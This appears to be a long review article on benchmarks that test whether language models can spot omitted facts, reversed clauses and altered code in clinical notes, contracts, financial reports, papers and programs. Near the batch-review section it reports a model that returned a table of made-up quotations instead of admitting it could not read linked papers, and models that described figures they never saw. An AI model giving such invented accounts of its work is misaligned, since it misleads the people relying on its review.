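Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed the last step. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the edit read badly. The final test had 293 notes with a missing fact, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 clean notes. About half of the 293 had no trace of the fact, and in the rest the researchers had deliberately left a fragment or a second mention.

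Eight basic judges, all using the same GPT model with reasoning switched off, read each note with its transcript. They rated the note with an error below the version without it in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Chance is 50%, with ties counted as half.

Better instructions helped only a little. Another judge, which the researchers already used in their commercial work, had a prompt that said "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised its hit rate to 25.6%, from 13.1% with the line merely deleted, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. Asking a judge eight times and combining the answers also did little, as did having software optimise the prompts when the judges had no room to reason.

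### Turning a gap into a question

A judge asked whether a note is missing anything has no specific fact to look up, such as an antibiotic allergy. Fox and colleagues therefore built a pipeline that lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, removes unsupported or duplicate facts, and grades the rest by importance. It then checks the note for each fact and flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

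Their prompt optimiser had independently produced a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check them. With reasoning off, this prompt was useless, flagging 23.0% of notes with a missing fact and 21.9% of clean notes. With reasoning on, it had the best net score of all:

| Method | Hit rate on missing facts | False-alarm rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best basic judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 1.8 |
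| Best basic judge that answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% | 10.2 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 21.9 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 30.7 |

The single prompt cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But the pipeline identifies the missing fact, while the prompt returns only a score, so someone has to reread the whole note to find out what is wrong.

The list accounted for only about a third of the pipeline's advantage. On a smaller set of pairs, a basic judge that gave one overall score ranked 57% correctly without the list and 63% with it. The simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 79%. An overall score barely changes when one fact is missing, because a note that lacks one of 38 facts is still 97% complete.

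The pipeline's gain probably comes from checking individual facts. Its similarity to the method that created the test might have given it an unfair advantage, but a separate method with its own prompts, which also checked facts one by one, ranked 80% of the same pairs correctly.

Listing and checking also has weaknesses. The pipeline's overall score ranked only 66% of pairs correctly when a fact had been added or altered, since an invented statement removes nothing from the list, so a reviewer would also need to run an ordinary check. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes in which the missing fact was still stated in full somewhere else, and the single prompt flagged only four.

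Contracts can have the same problem. If someone deletes "except for gross negligence" from the liability cap, the phrase may still appear in the insurance clause. The reviewer should ask whether the liability cap excludes gross negligence, not whether the contract mentions it.

False alarms were also much more common on real notes from commercial scribes, at 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because real notes leave out many facts and the notes counted as clean had not been checked against a complete list. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and had a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

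The results also depend on the model. A basic judge using a Gemini model caught about 20% of the constructed omissions with a false-alarm rate below 4%, and no basic judge using the GPT model matched that combination. Stronger models with more time to reason might do better.

Fox and colleagues did not test doctors on these notes. They cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions. The doctors caught about the same share of factual errors, so they missed many omissions but did not have the models' particular weakness. That was a different task, though, and people have caught up to 92% of errors in easier ones. In the clinical-notes study itself, a doctor reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best basic judge disagreed, without knowing which had said what, and agreed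 with the pipeline every time. (The doctor was one of the study's authors.)

### When nobody has a list

A contract reviewer who has an earlier draft, a summary of the agreed terms or the company's standard contract can use it to list the exceptions and safeguards to look for. Without any of these, the reviewer must first work out what should be there. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) suggests that models are bad at this. In its tests, models checked sets of acceptable answers for wrong entries and for missing ones. On one group of sets, a strong model detected wrong entries 94% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 64%. The same model reported missing answers in 64% of the incomplete sets but also in 54% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

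In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) had more success with missing permission checks in web applications. Suppose an application shows an invoice to any logged-in user who enters its number. This is a serious flaw if each invoice belongs to one customer, but not if all users are meant to share the invoices. The model can't tell which is true from a general checklist, so it has to infer the rule from the rest of the code.

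Their system first maps every route, meaning every address and type of request that the application accepts. For each route, a model works out what the code should guarantee, looks for the lines that enforce it, and tries to describe a request that would break that guarantee. The system found 19 of 30 real flaws, and for 17 of those 19 it also cleared the repaired version. The same model found only three when the researchers just asked it to audit the code. It used an average of 59 of the 200 steps allowed and usually ended by reporting that the audit was finished.

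Most of the improvement came from examining every route separately. Working out the rule first cut reports by a third without reducing the number of flaws found. Even so, another model confirmed only 51% of the reports.

A model reviewing a contract could try the same approach by working out what each clause should guarantee before checking whether it does. For a liability cap, it would list the losses that a customer would not normally agree to limit, probably including those from gross negligence. Nobody has tested this on contracts with deleted exceptions. It may work less well than on code, because an application has many similar routes to learn from, while a contract may have only one liability cap. The deletion might still leave a clue, such as a definition of "gross negligence" that no clause uses.

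The list also has to be selective. One method in the clinical study checked about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of clean notes. Checking for every possible safeguard would probably flag nearly every contract, since many suppliers legitimately offer less protection than customers would like. A short list of common safeguards would avoid most of those false alarms, but it would not include an exception negotiated for a single deal. The reviewer needs a record of the negotiation, such as an earlier draft or emails, to discover that such an exception is missing.

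## Can a model find the altered statement when it has no original?

Without the original, a reader can detect a reversed clause only if it conflicts with another part of the document, with the law or with normal practice. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models missed many edits that did create such a conflict. In one test on contracts, most models flagged sound documents more often than altered ones.

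### One clause in three leases

Suppose someone changes "shall" to "may" in a lease, which now contains this (invented) clause:

> The Landlord may repair the heating within 14 days of a complaint.

One clause in a lease for a flat might let the landlord choose whether to repair the heating, while a later clause lets the tenant withhold rent "if the Landlord misses the deadline for repairing the heating". A careful reader can spot the conflict without knowing any law, because a landlord who doesn't have to make the repair can't miss a deadline for it.

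Another lease for a flat might have no such clause, but housing law in many places requires landlords to keep the heating working. A reader who knows this can object to the wording but still can't tell whether somebody altered the lease or the landlord wrote it that way.

Now suppose that one company rents a storage unit from another. No law requires heating there, no other clause mentions it, and landlords in this trade accept the duty to repair about as often as they refuse it. An honest landlord might then have written the altered lease word for word. Any reviewer who sees only the text, including a better model, is as likely to flag the honest lease as the altered one, so the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate and the net score is zero.

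How normal a term is depends on how many honest landlords use it. Suppose one lease in 1,000 has this wording because of tampering. If half of all honest landlords also use it, a reviewer who flags it will flag about 500 honest leases for every altered one. If only 2% use it, the number falls to about 20. That is still a lot of false alarms, but a lawyer could reasonably ask about a term that 98% of honest landlords don't use.

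A test score therefore depends on how much evidence the designers leave in the documents. In the financial news test described earlier, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than chance on single paragraphs, which often contain nothing to confirm or contradict a claim such as "shares rose". Most of the tests in this section plant contradictions, so they measure how well models find edits like the one in the first flat's lease, but not edits like the one in the storage lease.

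### How much the rest of a contract reveals

Most contracts contain more evidence about each term than the storage lease does. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) measured this by hiding a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated, typically one about what happens if some event occurs. They gave readers the rest of the contract and a situation in which the missing term would matter, then asked them to predict the term. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%.

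A model could do this by knowing what is usual in such deals, without using the contract's text. To test this, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contracts to reverse which side they favoured, but kept the market and the law the same. The models' predictions changed with the text. Accuracy also fell when the researchers withheld the contract. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the particular contract's wording.

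These results suggest a way to review a contract without the original. A program could hide each clause in turn, have a model predict it from the rest of the contract, and compare the prediction with the actual clause. If the model predicts that the landlord "must" repair the heating and the clause reads "may", a person should check it. Arbel and Hoffman did not test this method because they were studying how courts might fill gaps in contracts.

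False alarms would be the main difficulty. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. The method would therefore flag roughly 40% of genuine but unusual terms, which look just like altered ones. The rewriting experiment also suggests that someone could evade the method by altering several clauses in the same direction, because the rest of the contract would then make each altered clause look more natural.

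### Contracts with planted contradictions

The most direct test on contracts is CLAUSE, which Roy Choudhury and colleagues released in November 2025 and published in March 2026. They made more than 7,500 altered contracts from two public collections, CUAD (about 510 commercial contracts) and ContractNLI (about 607 contracts, mostly confidentiality agreements). Each altered contract usually contains several edits. The edits introduce five kinds of flaw: ambiguity, omission, misused terms, poor structure and inconsistency. Each kind comes in two forms, one that contradicts another part of the contract and one that conflicts with US law.

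Many of these edits weaken a duty. In one example from the editing instructions, an employer that had to provide meal breaks now only has to encourage employees to take them.

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the edits, and Gemini 2.5 Flash screened them with instructions to reject any contradiction within a contract if it was subtle, open to interpretation or visible only to a legal expert, and to reject when in doubt. The edits that passed should therefore be fairly blatant. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, and three researchers in language technology accepted 98.6% of the edits they checked.

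In the main task, a model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a contract contained "any" discrepancy. The paper reports that the models also had the original, but the published prompt has room for only one contract, so the models seem to have judged each version separately.

The table shows results for edits that made two parts of a CUAD contract contradict each other. The false-alarm rates are not in the paper but follow from its accuracy, precision and recall.

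| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 95% | −5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% | −20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 83% | −31 |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged contracts altered to contain direct contradictions more often than unaltered ones, although such contradictions should be among the easiest flaws to find without the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly every contract, altered or not, as it did for every other kind of flaw in CUAD contracts, including the ambiguous wording described earlier.

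The result for GPT-4o mini is stranger because its score is far below the zero expected from guessing. Something made this model more likely to flag the unaltered contracts than the altered ones. Roy Choudhury and colleagues don't explain this. One possible explanation is that the two sets of files differed in some other way, such as length or formatting, in which case the scores partly measure that difference.

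The question also works poorly for long contracts. Real contracts often contain a wrong cross-reference or an undefined term, so "yes" may be the correct answer even when nobody has altered anything. A fairer test would require the model to point to the planted flaw.

Another task in CLAUSE required the models to list each faulty passage, explain the problem and, where the flaw conflicted with outside law, cite the law. Two language models graded the explanations, giving them about 4 out of 5 for clarity but never more than 2.6 on average for completeness. The best model cited the right law less than 14% of the time. When the prompt included a worked example, the models missed fewer flaws but also reported more that the researchers had not planted.

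In a further task, the models saw only altered contracts and had to say whether the flaw conflicted with the contract itself or with outside law. On CUAD, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 47% to 52% of the time, which is about chance.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025. None was the strongest available when the researchers ran the test, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do with a contract.

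### Financial reports

In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) gave stronger models a similar test on financial documents. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 375 documents, and creating, labelling and reviewing each inconsistency took two hours on average. The median document had 35,000 tokens, or about 60 pages. The models had to list every inconsistency they found, and a model succeeded if its list included the inserted one.

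| Source of documents | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics | 10,000 | 87% | 88% | 83% |
| Reports on planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67% | 71% | 49% |
| Quarterly company reports | 63,000 | 73% | 61% | 20% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 45% | 23% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 40% | 21% |
| All sources | 63,000 | 64% | 61% | 39% |

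These hit rates are much more impressive than those in CLAUSE because the model had to identify the problem rather than just flag that there was one. But 204 of the 375 inconsistencies involve numbers. In one example, the text gives a sum as $32,813,163 and the table below it gives $38,813,163. Only 63 involve concepts or logic, such as listing revenue due in more than a year under short-term liabilities. The overall scores therefore depend more on checking figures than on noticing reversed statements.

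Every document contained an inserted error, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. Instead, the experts checked GPT-5's reports of inconsistencies other than the inserted ones, using 25 documents from each source. GPT-5 had made an average of 2.6 such reports per document, and the experts judged 52.5% of them to be real inconsistencies already in the published text. The experts initially agreed on only 58.8% of the reports and settled the rest by discussion. On 50 computer science papers, two of the researchers judged 136 of 196 reports to be real.

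By these figures, a typical published document contains at least one inconsistency that its authors missed. Anyone looking for a deliberate edit will have to separate it from ordinary mistakes. The model can help find both, but it can't distinguish them.

Natural mistakes were harder to find than inserted ones. Lovering and colleagues also collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found errors, mostly wrong sums in long tables. The best models found at most 11% of them. The model found the inconsistency in 12 of 25 papers whose authors had later corrected one. The researchers also ran the models on late drafts of their own paper. According to Lovering, the models found five inconsistencies but missed a table whose columns were in the wrong order.

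*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing reversed statements. It uses 973 financial documents, almost all in Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors of 15 types. Two of the types are contradictions. One is a contradictory statement, such as one that describes a project as "not eligible for bidding" and yet open for public bidding. The other is a pair of contradictory clauses, such as one that forbids ending a contract early under any circumstances, followed by one that allows it.

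| Model | Contradictory statements: hit rate | Contradictory statements: precision | Contradictory clauses: hit rate | Contradictory clauses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 31.9% | 43.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 14B, with reasoning | 20.7% | 49.4% | 16.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, without reasoning | 17.3% | 20.2% | 11.3% | 8.0% |

An answer counted as correct only if it quoted the faulty sentence and named the right type of error, so some apparent false alarms are answers that quoted the right sentence but named the wrong type. GPT-4o may also have led partly because it wrote the errors and helped filter them.

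Reasoning raised Qwen's hit rate only a little but made its reports far more precise. Extra training on similar errors then raised its F1 from 29.2% to 51.1% on contradictory statements, but only from 25.5% to 29.4% on contradictory clauses.

He and colleagues also asked two finance students to review 100 of the documents. The students found 44% of the errors in a broader group that includes contradictions, wrong calculations and conflicting dates. GPT-4o found 57% of such errors across the full collection. But 85% of the errors the students reported were real, compared with 28% of those GPT-4o reported. People who use a model like this for a first pass would therefore catch more errors than if they read the documents without it, but most of the passages they checked would have no error.

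GPT-4o was already an old model when He and colleagues published these results. They tested GPT-5 only on a small English collection of 56 documents with 198 errors of all types. GPT-5 found 50% of the errors, and 57% of its reports were correct.

### Reversed findings in research papers

Models have done worse at finding altered statements in research papers than in financial documents, even though reversing a statement of a paper's main finding should leave plenty of evidence. Papers usually repeat that finding in the abstract, the discussion and the tables.

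In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert errors into papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Each error had to invalidate one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial edits, leaving 713 paper-error pairs. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, with the planted error among its top three passages for 19.2% of the pairs and among its top ten for 39.1%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 12.6% and 21.5%.

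The test does not measure false alarms, but the top-ten score implies that someone who checked ten passages per paper would read about 26 passages for each planted error that GPT-5 found. Some of the other passages might contain real mistakes. Writing the errors did not give a model any obvious advantage in finding them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 448 of the 713 errors and had the lowest top-ten score, at 19.8%.

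Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions. Some of the errors reversed a trend, changing, for example, "accuracy improves with depth" to "accuracy degrades with depth" while the tables still showed the improvement. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Pixtral Large, then reviewed the papers. Neither caught any of the reversed trends when asked for an ordinary review.

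The models did better on errors that a reader can recognise within one sentence. With only the text, Pixtral found 67% of the faulty statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. But a reader needs the table to see that a sentence saying accuracy "degrades" is wrong. That difference could explain only part of the failures on trends, because Pixtral also found 36% of the numbers that conflicted with results elsewhere in the paper.

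Across all types of error, the models found 12.1% when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to check claims against the results, tables and figures. Xi and colleagues describe a similar 2023 finding by Liu and Shah, in which GPT-4 was poor at finding flaws when asked to review a paper but better when asked specifically to look for errors. Alharbi gives no false-alarm rate, so some of the gain from the stricter prompt may have come from flagging more statements overall, including correct ones. Neither model is close to the current best, so their complete failure on trends may not apply to newer models.

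A more recent model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, found some reversed claims in a small experiment. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three changes in each of 150 published papers: a spelling mistake, a reversal such as "improvements" to "deteriorations", and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". In the runs that worked properly, the model found 6 of 12 reversals and 9 of 12 absurd phrases. With so few cases, the true rate for reversals could be from about 25% to 75%. The rate of false alarms is also unclear. In one paper, none of the six changes the model reported had been planted, but nobody checked whether they were real mistakes.

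Real errors in papers seem to be at least as hard to find. Parekh and colleagues cite a 2025 test called SPOT, which used 83 published papers with errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's reports were correct.

### Longer documents and larger batches

A long document gives a reviewer more text to check a clause against, but also more text in which to overlook the conflict. In the tests on financial documents, the second effect was stronger. Lovering et al. estimate that the hit rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 2.6 percentage points for every extra 10,000 tokens, after allowing for the source of the document and the type of error. At that rate, adding 100,000 tokens would lower the hit rate by 26 points. He et al. report that F1 fell from 40.2% to 16.7% as documents grew from about 2,500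 to 50,200 words. Neither result proves that length caused the decline, because long documents can be harder in other ways. A bond prospectus, for example, is more technical than a short research note.

The obvious remedy is to split the document into pieces, but this has a cost. He and colleagues tried it with small open models and compared the average results:

| What each request contained | Hit rate | Precision |
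|---|---|---|
| Whole document, all error types | 28.5% | 36.9% |
| Whole document, one error type | 36.7% | 15.8% |
| One piece of the document, all error types | 38.0% | 14.6% |

When the document was split, the model found more errors, but its precision fell by more than half. Asking about one type of error at a time in the whole document had nearly the same effect. One likely reason is that each extra request gives the model another chance to report an error, whether or not there is one.

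These averages include many errors that a reader can spot in a single sentence, such as a date of 31 April. Splitting the document is riskier for edits that reverse its meaning, because a model cannot detect a contradiction between page 2 and page 40 unless it is given both. For a contract, a better approach would be to keep the whole text in the prompt and ask about one clause at a time, for instance whether any other clause implies that the landlord must repair the heating. This would still require many requests and probably produce many false alarms, but each request would include the evidence needed to answer it.

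Putting several documents in one request has no such advantage unless the documents are related. In a small test reported in *Large Language Models for Analyzing Enterprise Architecture Debt in Unstructured Documentation* (2026), one model judged 14 of 30 business documents correctly when it received them one at a time and 10 of 30 when it received them in batches of ten, which is a small difference.

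Parekh and colleagues report a far larger drop. Gemini 3.0 Pro found 3 of 6 planted changes when it checked papers one at a time, 18 of 30 in two small batches, and 4 of 144 (2.8%) in their "large-batch" test. They used the free version of the model and ran each test only once.

Batch size is unlikely to explain this collapse. The large-batch test split 48 papers into six batches of eight, but the model had found 71% of the planted changes in a "small" batch of seven. One extra paper should not make so much difference. The researchers had also given the model links to the papers instead of pasting in the text, and they acknowledge that it may have failed to open them, in which case the result would not measure its ability to find the changes.

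The model returned a neat table of errors instead of reporting a problem. The table had page numbers and supposed quotations, and it included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", neither of which appeared in any of the papers. Similarly, when Alharbi's models received a paper's text without its figures, half of their reviews described the missing figures.

Parekh and colleagues recommend that a program check every reported phrase against the document. An ordinary text search can do this, and it would have rejected the squirrel and the toaster, but it would not have revealed the other 140 changes the model failed to report. To guard against missed changes, the reviewer should paste in the text rather than a link, and confirm that the model can quote a few sentences from each document before relying on a report that nothing is wrong.

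## Can a model see that a small code change alters what a program does?

A model that can compare two versions of a short program and reason before answering almost always detects that they behave differently. But when it sees only one version of a function from a real project at a time, it usually classifies the faulty and repaired versions the same way. The evidence is firmer for code than for contracts because researchers can run both versions of a program to check whether an edit changed its behavior.

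### Short programs, side by side

Saghatchian and colleagues built SCRBench, a collection of 67,658 pairs, each containing two versions of a Python program. They tested five models on 4,500 pairs, half with the same behaviour in both versions and half with different behaviour. They altered the programs automatically in nine ways. Four change what the program does: swapping arithmetic operators such as + and −, reversing comparisons such as `<` and `>`, swapping "and" with "or", and flipping a True or False. The other five, such as adding a line that never runs, don't affect what the program does.

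The table shows how often Qwen3-235B was right about whether two programs were equivalent and, if not, which of the nine kinds of change was responsible.

| Number of changes | Equivalence, immediate answer | Equivalence, with reasoning | Responsible change, immediate answer | Responsible change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 100% | 93.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 99.6% | 52.4% | 92.7% |
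| 3 | 88.1% | 99.6% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 82.6% | 99.6% | 24.0% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 79.3% | 99.3% | 18.2% | 91.3% |
| All pairs | 88.0% | 99.6% | 43.5% | 93.5% |

Adding a worked example to the instruction to reason raised the equivalence score to 99.7% and left the other score at 93.5%. Without the instruction to reason, adding the example lowered both scores.

When Qwen answered immediately, harmless changes made it harder to identify the one that altered the program's behaviour. With five changes, it named the right one 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four kinds of change that can alter behaviour.

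Even with reasoning, Qwen named reversed comparisons less reliably (86.9%) than swaps of "and" and "or" (99.8%). In Baral's test on Quebec statutes, the same kind of swap was among the edits that lowered similarity scores least. The contrast makes sense because "and" and "or" have exact meanings in code, while swapping them in a statute may change very little.

Weaker models did much worse. GPT-4.1 nano, also told to reason, recognised 99.3% of the altered programs but only 11.6% of the equivalent ones, so it wrongly judged nearly nine in ten equivalent pairs to be different.

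The near-perfect scores come from short introductory exercises, which are an easy kind of program. Saghatchian and colleagues kept a change that altered behavior only if it made the program fail one of its tests, which rules out edits that the tests would miss. The operator swaps also apply throughout a program, so every + becomes − and every − becomes +, which gives a model several chances to detect the change. Someone hiding a change would alter one operator in a much longer file, in a place that no test covers.

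In the hardest task, the models had to list every change in a valid order. The best model did this for 39.3% of pairs, and no model did it for more than 1.1% of pairs with five changes. However, a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong, and a reviewer rarely needs the full history.

### Changes that alter nothing

A reviewer also has to recognise edits that look significant but have no effect. Programmers meet this problem in mutation testing, where they make small changes to a program to see whether its tests fail. Some of these altered programs, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them.

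Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, tested 13 models on mutants in Java and C. They used about half of their 4,390 pairs for training and the rest for testing. GPT-4, in a version from 2023, saw both programs and had to answer only "yes" or "no". The published scores imply these results:

| Language | Real changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged |
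|---|---|---|
| Java | 1,377 of 1,401 (98%) | 226 of 249 (91%) |
| C | 89 of 91 (98%) | 430 of 453 (95%) |

GPT-4 therefore treated almost any difference in the code as a difference in behaviour. Its hit rate was very high, but a programmer would learn little from its answers beyond the fact that the code had changed, which `diff` already shows.

Much smaller models did better after training on the task. UniXcoder, with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), missed 9 of the 1,401 Java changes that altered what a program did and wrongly flagged 89 of the 249 that did not. These results may not carry over to other software, because the model was trained on other changes to the same 19 Java programs used in the test.

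Shu and colleagues sorted 129 errors by cause. The totals suggest that nearly all came from the best trained model for each language:

- In 37 cases, the model misjudged a rule of the language, usually an operator that changes a variable while reading it. For example, replacing `fdist` with `--fdist` subtracts 1 from a distance before the program stores it, but the model judged the two versions equivalent.
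- In 33 cases, the old and new comparisons overlapped. One function checks that a vertical separation is at least a minimum (`>=`), and the altered version requires it to equal the minimum exactly (`==`).
- In 32 cases, the model overlooked something that earlier lines had established. Suppose a function stops whenever a quantity is negative. After that point, "not equal to 0" and "greater than 0" mean the same thing, although elsewhere they would not.
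- In 19 cases, the model had to do some algebra to see that two expressions always give the same result.
- Only eight cases involved an outright reversal, such as `>=` becoming `<` or `<=`.

The counts don't show how common each kind of change was in the test, and the models are much less capable than current ones. Still, the third cause would be a problem for any reviewer who looks only at the changed line. A model needs to see at least the rest of the function to know which values can reach that line.

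Comments can also mislead a model about what code does. *TREAT* tests whether models can predict a program's output when added comments contradict the code. GPT-4.1 answered immediately, and its accuracy fell from 78.8% to about 55%. GPT-5 reasoned first and stayed at 99.5%. Qwen3-235B also reasoned first but lost more than a quarter of its original score. A comment that still describes the old behaviour could therefore help hide an edit from some models.

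### A flaw and its repair

Most tests of single-version review in code use security flaws. When programmers fix one, the project's history keeps the function as it was just before and just after the fix. PrimeVul pairs these two versions, labelling the earlier one vulnerable and the later one safe. Here is an invented example in the language C:

```
void save_name(const char *name, size_t length) {
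    char buffer[64];
    if (length > 64) return;
    memcpy(buffer, name, length);
    ...
}
```

The function sets aside room for 64 characters, and the third line makes it stop if the name is longer. Without that line, a long name would overwrite neighbouring memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take control of the program. Only the repaired version in the pair has the line. Deleting it would bring the flaw back, so the pairs also show what a harmful deletion looks like.

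In 2024, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 13% of PrimeVul pairs right. In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk published a much larger test of newer models, using PrimeVul, four similar collections and a set of 5,705 pairs they pooled from several sources. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, judged up to 200 pairs from each published collection and 1,000 from the pooled set. Another 61 open models judged the same 1,000 pooled pairs.

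Each model saw one function at a time and had to begin its answer with a verdict, followed by a short justification. The researchers asked about each function three times and took the majority verdict. Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six collections, the pair-correct rate ran from 6% to 25%. These are the results for the pooled set:

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
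|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.61 |

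Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, which is better than 65 of the 68 models did, but it would also reverse 25%. Most of the models in the table reversed very few. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both versions the same verdict in 80% of pairs. When its verdicts differed, it was right nine times out of ten. It flagged 71% of the vulnerable functions and 55% of the repaired ones.

GPT-5.2's results show how F1 rewards frequent flagging. The model flagged both versions in 82% of the pooled pairs, and it had or tied for the highest F1 on five of the six collections. But it never ranked higher than fifth among the seven models at judging pairs correctly.

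Model size made little difference. Averaged over the six collections, the net score was 11.4 for both Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 9.0 for the small Qwen3 8B, and 5.6 for GPT-5.2. An open model with 27 billion parameters did as well as Grok on the pooled set. Seven open models with extra training in security scored between −3 and 4.

Reasoning seems to matter more. Of the 15 open models with a net score above 5, 14 reasoned before giving a verdict, although fewer than half of the 61 models did. Reasoning was not enough by itself, since several other models that reasoned scored close to zero.

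For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was too close to zero to rule out chance. However, 64 of the 68 gave both versions in a pair the same verdict more often than they would have by guessing independently. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdict depends mainly on the text that both versions share. For example, a model may label a function that copies memory as dangerous whether or not the function checks the length first.

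They also checked whether their method had lowered the scores. Having another model read the full answers, instead of taking the verdict from the first line, changed the pair-correct rate by only 0.1 percentage points for the median model. Raising GPT-5.2's limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens increased its rate by about two points, which could be due to chance. But they used only one prompt, so a better one might have produced higher scores.

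### What the activations carry

A model might give both versions the same verdict because it doesn't detect the repair, or because it detects the repair but doesn't use that information. To investigate, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at the activations, the numbers a model calculates at each layer as it processes text, in six open models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a function is vulnerable. They tested the probe only on software projects left out of its training.

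The probe scored the vulnerable version higher than the repaired one in 81% to 82% of pairs. The models' own yes-or-no verdicts ranked 50% to 57% of pairs correctly, counting a pair as half right when both versions got the same verdict. The many ties don't fully explain the gap between the probe and the verdicts. The researchers also ranked the pairs by the probabilities each model assigned to "yes" and "no", which rarely tie, and only 45% to 55% of those rankings were correct.

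The probe could rely on length, though, because repairs usually add code. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so always picking the shorter version as the faulty one would beat the probe without any understanding of the code. The researchers therefore separately tested 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. Probes for 67 models ranked a median of 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only the words and symbols in the code. So the activations contain information beyond length and vocabulary.

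For the 125 pairs in which the repair had removed code, the median fell to 55%, close to chance. The probe seems to have learned to recognise the sort of code that repairs add, such as a length check, rather than dangerous code in general.

This resembles the negation experiments, in which a "not" shifted a model's internal scores without changing its answer. But comparing the probe with the models' verdicts is not entirely fair, because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled pairs in the same collection and the models did not. Cichoń and Dmitruk also didn't test whether strengthening the signal would change a verdict, so the models may carry this information without using it.

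### Why does another test report 90.8%?

*TREAT*, published in October 2025, reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs right. The best PrimeVul result in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test was 18%, by Grok 4.3. Both studies define a correct pair the same way, so the definition does not explain the gap.

The main difference is what the model sees. As noted earlier, *TREAT* shows it both versions at once, while Cichoń and Dmitruk show one at a time. *TREAT* also tested the models on 200 single functions from PrimeVul, about half of them vulnerable, which makes it possible to compare the two settings within one study:

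| Model | Single functions: accuracy | Pairs: correct | Pairs: both flagged | Pairs: both cleared | Pairs: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.8% | 90.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.5% | 81.7% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 80.3% | 13.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.5% | 73.3% | 18.0% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 25.6% | 72.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
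| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 79.3% | 7.4% |

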